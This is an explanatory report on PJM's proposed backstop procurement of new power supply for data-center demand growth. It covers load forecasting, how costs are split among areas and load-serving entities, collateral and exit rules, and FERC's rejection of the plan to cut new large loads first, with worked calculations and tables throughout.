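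If data centers in an area needed 500 accredited megawatts and the local utility was building 800, PJM would subtract only 500, because one area's new supply can't offset demand elsewhere.

The October amendments require customers who promise to cut their use at peak times to commit to a plan of at least five years, PJM Inside Lines reports. A data center therefore can't lower the target by promising cuts for a single summer. But its full demand could still return in the 2030s, and PJM would have bought no supply to cover it.

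### Why the target could fall to 630 megawatts

PJM will update its estimate of the shortage before making these subtractions. Electric distributors are to report their new large loads before sellers start submitting offers in March 2027, and PJM will set the final target on April 28.

Analysts at Jefferies estimated that the purchase could be as small as 630 megawatts after utilities lowered their large-load forecasts, Howland reported in November. If lower demand alone caused the change, and supply and the reserve target stayed the same, the forecast peak would have to fall by about 6,600 megawatts:

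6,831 MW − 630 MW = 6,201 MW

6,201 MW ÷ 0.9401 = 6,596 MW

That would be 4% of the peak PJM used in the July auction. Private contracts and promises to cut demand could account for some of the reduction, in which case the forecast would not have to fall as far.

A cut of that size would be large but not unheard of. In January 2026, PJM lowered its forecast for summer 2028 by about 4.4 gigawatts. It also lowered its forecast for summer 2027 by about 4 gigawatts, which reduced that year's shortage from 6.6 gigawatts to about 2.6, according to Utility Dive. PJM attributed the changes to stricter checks on data center projects and new assumptions about electric vehicles and the economy.

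Buying only 630 megawatts at the $555 limit would cost about $128 million a year, compared with $1.38 billion for the full 6,831 megawatts. One efficient gas plant of about 800 megawatts could meet the smaller target. However, PJM gives priority to plants that can open earliest, so batteries, upgrades and reopened plants might fill the whole target before PJM considered a gas plant opening in 2031. Developers of large plants may decide that preparing an offer and posting collateral isn't worth the trouble.

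### The long-range forecast has risen

PJM's forecasts for the 2030s, by contrast, have risen. In the January 2026 forecast, summer peak demand grows 3.6% a year to about 222 gigawatts in 2036, an increase of 65.7 gigawatts in ten years. In the previous forecast, it grew 3.1% a year.

The reductions were largest in the late 2020s and then shrank. Power Magazine's *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook but Maintains Steep Long-Term Growth Trajectory* gives a cut of 2,564 megawatts for 2026, 4,414 for 2028 and 1,630 for 2031. PJM seems to have concluded that many data centers would arrive later than planned, not that the region would eventually need fewer of them.

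If the forecast due in January 2027 follows the same pattern, the purchase will shrink because of lower demand in 2028, even though many of the plants that could take part would open in the early 2030s. PJM would leave later demand to private contracts, its yearly auctions and the market reforms it is still designing.

### How PJM forecasts data center demand

A data center company requests a connection from its local utility rather than from PJM, which has no waiting list of its own for large loads. PJM therefore relies on utilities to report the projects they expect. It asks for these reports in July, receives them in September, reviews them in the autumn and publishes the forecast in January. *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) describes how twelve utilities presented their latest requests on September 29, 2026.

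For the 2026 forecast, PJM accepted 34 of the roughly 60 gigawatts of additional large-load demand that utilities requested for 2030, according to Modo Energy, an energy research company.

*Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025) describes the main filters PJM applied. For the years that affect capacity auctions, PJM counted only projects with firm commitments. It also assumed that data centers would take at least 36 months to reach full size and would use 70% of the capacity they had requested.

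A 300-megawatt data center would then add 210 megawatts to the forecast at full size. If it opened in June 2027 and grew evenly over three years, PJM would count about 70 megawatts in summer 2028.

PJM has tightened the process for 2027. Utilities must ask customers whether they have requested the same connection elsewhere, and state regulators can comment. For the near-term years, a project needs a firm commitment, such as a service agreement or a construction contract. According to PJM (2026), the new template also covers who owns the site, whether the developer controls it and how far permitting has progressed.

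### Why utilities count too many data centers

Developers often apply for power in several places before choosing one. A company that wants a single 500-megawatt campus might apply to three utilities, which adds up to 1,500 megawatts if each utility reports the request. Speculators also buy land and apply for connections so they can sell the site to a data center company later. RTO Insider reports that both groups apply to utilities in several states.

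James Burke, the chief executive of the power producer Vistra, blamed speculation by developers for overstated connection queues across the country, especially in Texas (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). His view carries some weight because power producers generally benefit when investors expect high demand. The consultancy Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) estimates that US utilities had overstated data center growth by roughly 25 gigawatts, more than a quarter of the about 91 gigawatts in their five-year forecasts.

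Utilities may also have reasons not to look too closely at demand forecasts. They earn money on the wires they build for new customers. R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* points out that in states where utilities had to give up their power plants, some have used the recent auction results to argue that they should own plants again. Lower demand forecasts weaken that argument.

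The one direct comparison available is more reassuring. In May, PJM (2026) compared the data center demand it had forecast for summer 2025 with what utilities actually recorded in July:

| Zone | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Dominion | 5,563 MW | 4,970 MW |
| American Electric Power | 1,726 MW | 1,761 MW |
| Commonwealth Edison | 623 MW | 546 MW |
| Public Service Electric & Gas | 255 MW | 289 MW |
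| Other zones | 0 MW | 169 MW |
| Total | 8,167 MW | 7,735 MW |

The forecast was about 6% too high, mainly because of Dominion, even though PJM had published it only six months earlier, when most of those data centers were already running. The purchase depends on projects two years away, many of which haven't been built yet.

Those projects are also spreading to utilities with less experience. Dominion accounts for 62% of the large-load demand in PJM's forecast for 2026 but 36% for 2030. Four zones asked PJM to include large loads for the first time in 2026, so PJM has no earlier large-load forecasts from them to check.

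### Why the new forecasts may be too low

Stricter rules can exclude real projects. A gigawatt of new demand can appear within 12 to 18 months, so a data center that had no firm commitment in September 2026 could still be running by summer 2028. AI data centers may also fill up faster than the 36 months PJM assumes, or use more than 70% of the power they requested.

The purchase has also changed utilities' incentives. A high forecast used to raise costs across the whole region, but under the backstop plan, an area with more forecast growth pays a larger share of the bill. Ascend Analytics' *Key Implications of PJM’s Newly Released Proposal for its Backstop Procurement Process*, a commentary on the April plan, predicted that forecasts might become more conservative once they carried real costs, and that PJM might buy much less than planned. Developments Today's *PJM’s Latest Proposal Shows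 How Quickly Large-Load Growth Is Rewriting Power Planning* reported that Jefferies analysts also expected utilities to be cautious, because households could end up paying for unneeded capacity.

Utilities then lowered their forecasts, as predicted, but they would also have done so if the new checks had only removed duplicates and abandoned projects. Customers save money when a forecast drops a project that was never going to be built. If a utility leaves out a real project to avoid a charge, the shortage moves to a later year.

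### What the independent forecast adds

In June, PJM economist Bobbio (2026) told members that PJM had hired Charles River Associates, the consultancy that runs the matchmaking process, to check the utilities' requests and to produce a separate forecast of data center demand that does not start from those requests.

Stover and Patria (2026) explain in *LAS Meeting* that the consultancy first estimates how much power data centers across the country would demand for training AI models, running them for users, and ordinary computing. In the August draft, this demand grows by 17% a year until 2032 and 3% a year afterward, and the PJM region's share of the market stays at 35%.

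They then limit each year's total to what the scarcest input allows, whether that is power, chips or materials. Separately, they list individual projects, remove duplicates, and score each site on its location and the developer's progress. They use the national analysis to estimate how much demand PJM will see, and the project list to estimate where and when it will appear. A utility can't easily do this, because it doesn't know what its customers have requested elsewhere or how many chips manufacturers can deliver.

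The forecast could be too low because, when a limit holds back growth, the method calculates later growth from the reduced level. If data centers wanted 40 gigawatts but could get only 30, growth of 17% would bring the next year's demand to 35.1 gigawatts instead of 46.8. Stover and Patria assume that some of the missing demand disappears through delays, higher prices and more efficient computing. That may well be true, but companies that have been waiting for power could also connect quickly once it became available.

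PJM also risks circular reasoning, because if it expects fewer data centers due to scarce power and therefore buys less new supply, power will stay scarce. Patria told S&P Global that the limit is largely physical, since offering more money does not produce more turbines in the short term. That answers the concern well for new gas plants before 2030, but less well for batteries and for the early 2030s, when plants selected in the purchase could be running.

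The consultancy had planned to present its final results on October 14, but the agendas on PJM's *Load Analysis Subcommittee* page list its data center forecast for November 2 and November 24 instead. PJM will decide how much weight to give it in the January forecast.

### Buying too much or too little

If PJM buys 1,000 megawatts more than it needs, customers could pay up to $203 million a year, with commitments running until 2043. The loss would normally be smaller, because extra supply also tends to lower the price in the yearly auctions. If demand grows anything like PJM's long-range forecast, the region will need the plants within a few years anyway. Customers would lose the most if the data center boom ended and the expected demand never arrived.

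Inflated forecasts cost customers money through the yearly auctions even without the purchase. In October 2025, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's households, warned that the utilities' requests would also lead PJM to plan unnecessary power lines. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) puts the cost of forecasts for unbuilt data centers at more than $47 billion over three years, but that appears to be the total cost of all capacity in the three auctions. The market monitor estimates $21.3 billion, less than half as much.

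If PJM buys too little power, the harm depends on how often supply runs out. In September, the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission published a study by the consultancy Synapse of possible shortages. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) reported that in the study's worst case, the region would have shortages on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times PJM's standard.

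A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each shortage lasts five hours, an extra 1,000 megawatts would prevent cuts of the same size throughout, and one megawatt supplies 500 homes. At the $555 limit, the extra capacity would cost:

| Days with a shortage | Cuts prevented per year | Cost per megawatt-hour | Cost per home for each hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 500 MWh | $405,000 | $810 |
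| 13 a year | 65,000 MWh | $3,100 | $6 |

Few households would pay $810 to avoid an hour without power, but many would pay $6. PJM expects to miss its standard in 2028/2029, so the real figure for that year is probably below $810, though there is no evidence that it is close to $6. Under connect and manage, data centers without their own supply would also lose power before households, making a small shortage less harmful to everyone else.

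PJM can't quickly correct the mistake of buying too much power or too little. It can't cancel a commitment just because demand turns out lower than expected. If it discovered in summer 2028 that it had bought too little, a new gas plant would not be ready until about 2032. A target of 630 megawatts may be right for 2028/2029, but PJM's forecast for the 2030s gives it a reason to buy somewhat more.

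## Who would pay for the new supply?

PJM would bill load-serving entities in the areas where data centers are adding demand. Those companies would pass the cost on to their customers, and state rules would largely determine whether the data centers or all customers pay. Unless the cost is assigned to the data centers, all customers in the area would pay, including households.

The new backstop charge covers only the contracts for differences. It would be $230 per megawatt-day if the agreed prices averaged $555 and the auction price stayed at $325. Load-serving entities across the region would pay the rest through the yearly auctions.

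### From PJM to the customer

PJM first adds up what it owes under all the contracts. In an example from PJM's August presentation, one plant pays back $50,000 a day because the auction price is above its agreed price, while two others receive $100,000 and $40,000. PJM therefore has to collect $90,000 a day.

It divides this sum among areas according to their shares of the target. An area is usually the territory of one electric distributor, and a zone can contain several. The distributor then reports how many megawatts of the obligation belong to each load-serving entity, and PJM splits the area's bill in the same proportions:

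| Area | Share of target | Area's daily bill | Load-serving entity | Reported obligation | Company's daily bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 MW | $20,250 | AA | 400 MW | $18,000 |
| A | – | – | BB | 50 MW | $2,250 |
| B | 1,000 MW | $45,000 | CC | 600 MW | $30,000 |
| B | – | – | DD | 300 MW | $15,000 |
| C | 550 MW | $24,750 | EE | 600 MW | $24,750 |

The reported megawatts do not have to add up to the target. In area B they total only 900, but CC and DD still pay the full $45,000 between them.

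PJM does not control how a load-serving entity passes the charge on to its customers. An entity that serves mainly data centers can write the charge into its contracts with them. But if EE also supplies the households in area C, PJM would bill EE for the whole amount without determining which of its customers should pay.

If auction prices rose above the agreed prices, the same load-serving entities would receive the money that plant owners pay back.

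### Which areas would pay

Under the July plan, PJM based the shares on its forecast of large-load demand growth between summer 2026 and summer 2028. The forecast total for the region rises by 9,033 megawatts, from 10,524 to 19,557. The table shows the largest shares, with costs calculated for the full purchase at $230 per megawatt-day.

| Area | Forecast growth | Share | Accredited megawatts | Yearly charge |
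|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio | 2,019 MW | 22.4% | 1,527 | $128 million |
| Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative | 1,722 MW | 19.1% | 1,303 | $109 million |
| Commonwealth Edison (northern Illinois) | 1,173 MW | 13.0% | 887 | $74 million |
| PPL (Pennsylvania) | 1,085 MW | 12.0% | 821 | $69 million |
| Dominion's own area | 983 MW | 10.9% | 743 | $62 million |
| Rappahannock Electric Cooperative (Virginia) | 674 MW | 7.5% | 510 | $43 million |
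| Eight other areas | 1,377 MW | 15.2% | 1,041 | $87 million |

Four areas in the Dominion zone together account for about 39% of the cost. Dominion's own area had the most large-load demand in the 2026 forecast, but its share is smaller than the Northern Virginia cooperative's because PJM counts only growth. Data centers already running in 2026 add nothing to an area's share, although they also use capacity.

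Fifteen of the 29 areas on PJM's list had no forecast growth and would pay nothing. The July plan fixes each area's share for the full 15 years, so these areas would still pay nothing if data centers arrived there in 2030. Those data centers would benefit from plants that customers elsewhere pay for.

An area can lower its share by securing its own supply. In another of PJM's examples, new supply covers all the growth at Rappahannock and most of it at a smaller Virginia cooperative. Rappahannock's share falls to zero, and the regional target falls by 756 megawatts. AEP Ohio's share rises to 24.5%, but its allocation falls from 1,527 to 1,491 megawatts because PJM is buying less.

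### How the formula changed

In April, PJM planned to bill the electric distributors, which would also have set the final targets for their areas. By July, it had decided to bill load-serving entities instead, which already pay for capacity from the yearly auctions.

| | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives PJM's bill | Electric distributors | Load-serving entities | Load-serving entities |
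| Basis for an area's share | Forecast large-load growth from 2026 to 2029, adjusted by the distributor | Forecast growth from summer 2026 to summer 2028 | Firm large-load growth from the actual 2026 summer peak to the 2028/2029 forecast |
| Buyers' collateral | Existing credit rules | $1.5 million per accredited megawatt | A lower uniform rate |
| Opt-outs | None, but distributors could lower their targets | Two | One |

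The October changes came after FERC suspended the plan. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts and Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Procurement Proposal*, FERC opened a written hearing on the cost allocation, the buyers' collateral and the rules for leaving PJM.

Suppose an area was forecast to have 1,000 megawatts of large-load demand in 2026 and 2,000 in 2028. The July formula would count 1,000 megawatts of growth. If the actual figure for summer 2026 was only 800, and customers had firm commitments for 1,700 of the 2,000 megawatts, the October formula would count 900:

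1,700 MW − 800 MW = 900 MW

Measuring growth from actual demand assigns a larger share of the cost to areas whose utilities had overestimated 2026 demand, as Dominion did for 2025. Counting only firm growth reduces the cost share for areas with many speculative projects. Both changes make the shares more accurate, but distributors still report the growth that determines their areas' bills. Because the shares add up to 100%, if a distributor reports too little growth, other areas pay part of its area's cost.

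PJM Inside Lines mentions no change to the 15-year term of the shares or to the rule that all customers pay if nobody assigns the cost.

### Why PJM can't bill data centers directly

A data center normally buys electricity as a retail customer, at rates that states control. PJM can charge the data center's supplier but can't tell the supplier how to recover the money. PJM told FERC that the plan's success depends on states protecting other customers from these costs (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

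The governors promised in January to have regulators create suitable rates, but some states may not have them in time. In its July decision, PJM acknowledged that without such rates it was unclear which customers would pay. If a distributor reports no obligations, PJM divides the area's bill among all load-serving entities there, in proportion to the capacity their customers need, so even a supplier that serves only households would receive part of it.

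The difference can be large. Suppose one area has 30% of the region's growth, or about 2,710 of the 9,033 megawatts. It would carry 30% of the purchase:

6,831.3 MW × 0.30 = 2,049 MW

2,049 MW × $230 × 365 = $172 million a year

Suppose also that the area's peak demand is 20,000 megawatts, including the new large loads, and that one megawatt supplies 500 homes. If every supplier passed on the charge in proportion to peak demand, the yearly costs would be:

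| | Only new large loads pay | Everyone pays |
|---|---|---|
| New large loads together | $172 million | $23 million |
| All other customers together | $0 | $149 million |
| One 300-megawatt data center | $19.0 million | $2.6 million |
| One home | $0 | $17 |

The data center would save more than $16 million, so its owner has little reason to want the state to act quickly. Few households would notice the $17 a year they would pay. In a smaller area, with a peak of 5,000 megawatts, the same bill would cost each home about $69. If PJM bought only 630 megawatts, the bill for the 30% share would fall to about $16 million, or less than $2 per home in the larger area.

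The federal government also wants large loads to pay. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) urges PJM to protect households and businesses from subsidizing those loads.

### If a data center never arrives

If a data center is canceled after PJM has bought the supply, the charge remains. The new plants still receive their agreed prices, and under the July plan the area's share of the charge stays the same until 2043.

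The first to pay more would probably be other large loads nearby. In PJM's example, company AA has 400 megawatts of the obligation in area A and BB has 50. Suppose 200 of AA's megawatts are for a data center whose developer gives up. The distributor can update the obligations daily, so it removes those 200 megawatts. The area still owes $20,250 a day, but BB now has 50 of the remaining 250 megawatts:

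$20,250 × 50 ÷ 250 = $4,050 a day

BB's bill rises from $2,250 to $4,050 even though its own customers have changed nothing. If all of AA's projects disappeared, BB would pay the entire $20,250. If BB's projects also disappeared, nobody would have an obligation left, and PJM would charge all customers in the area.

Many cancellations at once would also tend to lower the auction price, which would make the backstop charge larger. At an auction price of $175, the area with 30% of the purchase would owe $284 million a year instead of $172 million. But its customers would save far more on their regular capacity. A price drop from $325 to $175 would be worth about $1 billion a year to an area with a peak of 20,000 megawatts. Customers' total capacity bill would therefore be lower than it is now, though it would be lower still without the purchase.

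The April plan had a partial remedy because it let distributors transfer obligations to one another. If a developer had moved a project from Ohio to Virginia, the Virginia distributor could have agreed to take over the charge. The July plan's fixed shares rule this out. The obligation can still move to a data center's new supplier once that supplier has posted collateral and the old one has paid its outstanding bills.

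Howland (2026) reports in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that the Department of Energy wants PJM to track whether projects open or are delayed, reduced or canceled, so that it can help assign costs to the customers responsible. In July, PJM (2026) had announced a registry of large loads that distributors would have to keep supplying information to.

A registry can be used to identify a project that was never built, but it doesn't obligate the developer to pay. A canceled data center uses no electricity, so it has no supplier for PJM to bill. The local utility can recover the money only if the developer agreed in advance to minimum payments or provided a guarantee. The October plan's focus on firm growth should reduce this problem, because developers with signed commitments are more likely to build and easier to charge if they don't.

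### Collateral and unpaid bills

PJM also has to protect itself against load-serving entities that can't pay. Its July plan required them to post collateral of $1.5 million for each accredited megawatt of their obligation, in cash or as a bank letter of credit. A company with a 100-megawatt obligation would have had to post $150 million. In PJM's example, this amount stays the same until 2036/2037, when it begins to fall as the remaining payments shrink, and reaches about $20 million in the last year.

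That was a great deal of collateral for the charge it was meant to secure. PJM calculated the remaining payments at the full $555 per megawatt-day, even though the yearly auctions would normally cover much of that amount. At an auction price of $325, the company's backstop charges would add up to less than its collateral:

100 MW × $230 × 365 × 15 = $126 million

The requirement makes more sense if auction prices fall sharply. At the 2024/2025 price of $28.92, the company would owe about $19 million a year, and the collateral would cover nearly eight years of charges.

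Buyers would have had to post about $10.2 billion in collateral for the full purchase, compared with about $830 million from sellers. If banks charged 1% a year for letters of credit, the collateral would cost buyers about $102 million a year, on top of backstop charges of $573 million, and customers would probably pay for the collateral too.

The requirement also applied where PJM charged everyone in an area. In the area that carries 30% of the purchase, a supplier with 5% of the demand would have had to post about $154 million, even if it served no data centers. Small suppliers might have struggled to raise that much. In October, PJM proposed a lower rate and revised payment terms, but PJM Inside Lines does not give the new figure.

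If a load-serving entity defaults, the others that pay backstop charges cover the missing amount in proportion to their own bills. In PJM's earlier example, CC owes $30,000 of the $90,000 a day. If CC stopped paying and its collateral ran out, the other four companies would each pay 50% more:

| Company | Normal daily bill | Daily bill if CC defaults |
|---|---|---|
| AA | $18,000 | $27,000 |
| BB | $2,250 | $3,375 |
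| DD | $15,000 | $22,500 |
| EE | $24,750 | $37,125 |

AA, BB and EE would pay more even though CC is in a different area. Load-serving entities that owe no backstop charges would not have to contribute.

Buyers are better protected when a plant is late. They pay no backstop charge for capacity the plant doesn't deliver, and they receive the shortfall charges that PJM collects from the plant's owner. But if the owner doesn't pay, the load-serving entities don't receive that money.

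### Leaving PJM

The July plan included rules to stop transmission owners, the companies that own the region's high-voltage lines, from escaping the charge by leaving PJM. An owner whose area had been assigned backstop charges would have to pay all the remaining charges before it left. PJM would use the money to lower the bills of new large loads that stayed.

Suppose the area with 30% of the purchase left in June 2033, with ten years remaining. If PJM valued the obligation at the full $555, as it did in its collateral example, the exit payment would be:

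2,049 MW × $555 × 365 × 10 = $4.15 billion

It would be about $1.7 billion if valued at the $230 premium. Either amount would discourage a transmission owner from leaving. The higher amount would also include capacity payments that PJM normally collects through the auctions.

Under a different rule, an owner that took new plants out of PJM along with its lines would have to pay for arrangements that let PJM keep using the plants as capacity. If that was impossible, the owner would have to pay the plants' remaining contract value or take over the payments. Developers would have borrowed money expecting 15 years of support, and PJM did not want them to lose that support because of the owner's decision.

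In October, PJM revised the exit terms so that a departing load-serving entity remains responsible for its charges until the commitment ends.

### Who could opt out

PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Fact Sheet* lists two opt-outs in the July plan, besides the exemption for utilities that supply their own capacity. The first was for electric distributors whose rates states do not regulate, such as some municipal utilities and cooperatives. To qualify, a distributor had to prove that it couldn't assign the cost to its large loads and get written support from the large customer concerned, the governor, and the body that oversees its rates.

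If a distributor opted out for a data center, PJM would have bought less supply rather than charge other areas for those megawatts. For a 300-megawatt data center, the target would have fallen by 282 accredited megawatts, but the data center could still have connected and added to the shortage.

PJM dropped this opt-out in October. It is unclear whether the three Virginia cooperatives in PJM's July calculation would have qualified, but they account for about 28% of the target, so the opt-out could have affected a large part of the purchase. Without it, a cooperative has to find a way to charge its data centers or spread the cost among its members.

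PJM kept the second opt-out, for areas with programs under state law that cut demand at peak times. The programs must be in effect by 2028/2029. This exemption is easier to justify because customers would use less power when supply is short. But an area would avoid 15 years of charges in return for as little as five years of cuts, the minimum in the October version.

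## What happens to data centers that bring no new supply?

Under PJM's current rules, a data center without its own supply can connect, and in a shortage it has the same claim to power as other customers unless its state or utility has set different terms. PJM wanted new data centers without new supply to be among the first to lose power starting in June 2027, under a policy called "connect and manage" that its board announced in January 2026. FERC rejected that part of the plan on October 9, 2026.

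PJM (2026) told state legislators in August that large loads would have to bring new generation to get firm service. This policy was a middle course between two alternatives. The market monitor wanted PJM to have the authority to turn away large loads it could not serve reliably. FERC denied the monitor's complaint on March 23 because the monitor had not shown that PJM would break any legal requirement without that authority, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*. PJM could also have connected everyone on equal terms, but then households would have shared the risk of outages.

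PJM (2026) filed the detailed rules with FERC on August 13. It had renamed the policy Interim Resource Adequacy Service, partly to avoid confusion with a separate FERC case about how large loads connect to the grid.

### The 50-megawatt threshold and the registry

PJM defined a large load as peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at a single site. Affiliated facilities within a one-mile radius count as one site, so a company can't avoid the definition by splitting a 120-megawatt campus into three 40-megawatt buildings.

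The interim service would have applied only to large loads that started operating after June 1, 2027, and to growth that took a smaller site past 50 megawatts after that date. The wording did not clearly cover expansion at a site already above that threshold. This gap could have been considerable because many data center campuses grow in phases.

PJM intended the label to be temporary. If the region passed a test in the tariff for three delivery years in a row, presumably by having enough capacity, the cutoff date would move forward to the next year in which it failed. Data centers that had opened before the new date would no longer count as new.

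PJM needed to know where the large loads were to apply these rules, so it proposed a registry. Utilities would report each site's location, starting date, peak demand, planned growth, backup generators and any associated new capacity. State regulators, utilities, the market monitor and FERC would have access, and PJM would publish combined figures. Aton (2026) reported in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* that PJM's board made the registry mandatory, although the plan PJM's members preferred had a voluntary one.

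The registry is useful even without the interim service, because a single list makes duplicate requests easier to find.

### A shortage, step by step

Grid operators in North America use three levels of energy emergency alert, and the third is the most serious. The table combines the account in Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* with the sequence of actions in PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026). Only the second step would have been new.

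| Step | Alert level | What PJM does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Runs available plants, calls on customers who cut their use when prices are high, and stops exports and other deliveries that it has not guaranteed |
| 2 | 1 | Interim service: tells utilities to reduce demand in areas with new large loads that lack new supply |
| 3 | 1 | Calls on customers it pays to be ready to cut their use before an emergency |
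| 4 | 2 | Runs plants at their emergency maximum and calls on the remaining paid demand reductions |
| 5 | 3 | Uses backup generators, lowers the voltage and, if nothing else works, has utilities disconnect customers |

Suppose that on a January evening PJM has finished the first step and still needs 1,200 megawatts. New large loads without supply are using 1,500 megawatts in one area and 500 in another. PJM would divide the cut in the same proportions:

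1,200 MW × 1,500 ÷ 2,000 = 900 MW in the first area

1,200 MW × 500 ÷ 2,000 = 300 MW in the second area

If PJM needed 3,000 megawatts, it would ask for all 2,000 and then turn to the customers in the third step for the rest.

PJM would tell each electric distributor how many megawatts to cut, and the distributor, not PJM, would choose which customers to switch off under a plan approved by the state. PJM expected these plans to cut new large loads such as data centers first, but it could not require them to. Protection for households therefore depended on state rules, many of which did not exist yet.

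A data center with enough backup generators could keep its computers running on them. This has the same effect on the grid as shutting down, because the site stops drawing power from it. A data center with generators for only half its demand would have to shut down the other half or move that work to another site.

PJM's fact sheet gives no maximum length for a cut. Christopher Pilong, who directs operations planning at PJM, told FERC that PJM would call for cuts only when real-time conditions required them, so the cuts would presumably end once reserves recovered. A heat wave might require a few hours on several afternoons. A long cold spell would be harder on data centers that relied on backup generators, because they might need fuel deliveries in the same weather that caused the shortage.

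The service would also have been available only in delivery years when new large loads without supply had left PJM short of its reliability requirement. Areas whose utilities supply their own capacity were exempt.

#### Payment for being cut off

PJM proposed to pay large loads for the power they gave up, at up to half the rate it charges power plants that fail to deliver in an emergency. FERC had already accepted that level for customers in the third step. A data center could accept less or waive the payment, and states would decide which customers funded it.

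This part of the plan seems to conflict with the plan's purpose. Customers in the third step are paid for helping with a shortage, so a data center without new supply would be paid for helping with a shortage that its own demand had contributed to. The payment also makes signing a contract for new supply slightly less attractive.

#### Backup generators as a last resort

The Energy Department has allowed PJM to use backup generators whether or not their owners have brought new supply. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) describes an emergency order that PJM requested and received on September 1. The order let PJM, working with local utilities, direct backup generators to run as a last resort just before or during a level 3 alert. It also required PJM to run specified power plants as needed. The order expired on September 8.

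Such an order can prevent some outages, but it gives data centers no particular reason to pay for a new plant. It is temporary, and it applies much later in a shortage than the interim service would have, after PJM has called on most of the customers it pays to cut their use.

### What counted as bringing new capacity

A large load could avoid the interim service by bringing its own new capacity. Under the proposed rules, its load-serving entity had to secure new accredited capacity at least equal to the load's peak demand. A 300-megawatt data center would need 300 accredited megawatts, for example from a gas plant with a maximum output of about 385 megawatts:

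300 MW ÷ 0.78 = 385 MW

As in the matchmaking process, data centers could combine or share plants, but two customers could not claim the same megawatts.

PJM wanted the capacity to be new and to stay in the region. A new plant's owner generally had to offer its capacity in the yearly auctions for ten delivery years in a row and accept whatever price each auction produced. Without this requirement, a plant could have qualified a data center for firm service and then left PJM's market a few years later.

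PJM would fix the plant's accredited value for this purpose in the first year of the arrangement. If the plant's rating later fell from 78% to 75%, the data center would still count as fully covered. This would make long contracts safer for data centers, but PJM might treat a load as covered when its plant no longer provided enough accredited capacity.

The timing was stricter than in the backstop procurement. An arrangement would start protecting a data center only in the first delivery year for which the new capacity had sold in an auction. A data center that opened in 2028 with a contract for a plant due in 2031 could help lower PJM's purchase target, but PJM could still cut its power in the meantime. The difference makes sense because a plant that hasn't been built can't supply power during a shortage.

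The one other way for large loads to count as covered, without signing anything themselves, was for PJM to buy supply through the backstop and assign enough of it to their area. Other customers might then have paid for part of a data center's protection, depending on how the state divided the backstop charge.

### Leaving data centers out of the auction

The August filing would also have changed the yearly auction, starting with the one for 2029/2030. PJM planned to exclude new large loads from the demand curve if they had no new supply, so it would not buy capacity for them. They would return to the curve once their new capacity took part in the same auction or PJM assigned them capacity from the backstop.

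In the earlier example with three 40-megawatt plants, leaving out the data center would cut the auction's daily cost from $36,000 to $9,600. But the $300 plant would not sell its capacity, so PJM would have less supply and would be more likely to need to cut the data center's power.

The exclusion covered only growth beyond the amount in the 2028/2029 forecast. Data centers in that forecast, including some that did not exist yet, would still have affected the auction price.

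The change could have affected the auction planned for December 2026. In late August, Maryland's People's Counsel, David Lapp, asked PJM to confirm that it could still adjust the auction's inputs if it received new information about large loads. PJM's chief executive discussed the pending proposal in his September 1 reply (Mills, 2026). PJM had asked FERC to approve the rules by October 12, early enough to publish a new demand curve.

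### Why FERC rejected most of the plan

FERC accepted the definition of a large load and the registry, but rejected the interim service and the rules for bringing new capacity. According to Troutman Energy Report, FERC found that parts of the rejected proposals appeared to fall outside its authority, and that PJM had not shown the others to be reasonable and free of undue discrimination. FERC could split its decision because PJM had said that some parts could be approved without the rest. The exclusion from the auction could not take effect on its own, because PJM had said it depended on the new-capacity rules.

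#### Jurisdiction

Most data centers are retail customers, and states regulate retail service. PJM had tried to stay within federal jurisdiction by describing the interim service as a condition on transmission and letting states and electric distributors choose which customers would lose power. PJM called this "cooperative federalism".

FERC was not persuaded and found that PJM's plan for cutting large loads "intrudes on state jurisdiction", according to Howland's summary of the decision in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). PJM's position was difficult from the start. It could not promise that data centers would lose power first if states were free to choose which customers to cut, but requiring that order would mean deciding which retail customers kept their power.

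#### Fairness

FERC also found that the plan might be discriminatory. Federal law allows utilities to treat customers differently only for a good reason. PJM argued that new large loads were a separate class because their demand had caused the shortage, and that each could avoid the cuts by bringing new capacity.

The argument has some merit, since data centers account for most of the recent growth in demand. But the cutoff date would have treated customers differently even when they had the same effect on the grid. A 300-megawatt data center that opened in May 2027 would have kept its normal service, while an identical one that opened in July could have lost power first. Smaller customers that together added 300 megawatts would also have been exempt, although they would have added just as much to the shortage.

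PJM pointed out that FERC had accepted interruptible service for large loads elsewhere. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, can connect large loads before they have enough supply or grid upgrades, provided it may interrupt them. FERC also required PJM to offer a similar service to data centers beside power plants, and it set terms for that service in June, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

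The National Law Review describes that service as a temporary option for customers who choose to connect sooner, while they wait for grid upgrades. These customers agree to power cuts before an emergency and pay nothing for capacity in the meantime. PJM's interim service would have applied automatically to new large loads without enough new supply, which may help explain why FERC treated the two services differently.

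PJM could answer the fairness objection with better evidence or a different dividing line between customers. The jurisdictional objection is harder to resolve because the states hold the authority PJM lacks. SEJ's news summary *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) describes the issue as now largely up to the states.

### What a contract is still worth

PJM had expected the interim service to encourage private contracts, including those from the matchmaking process. Data center companies told PJM that they needed to know the rules before finalizing contracts for new supply. After the October order, PJM has no rule that would cut a data center's power first, so a contract no longer protects against that.

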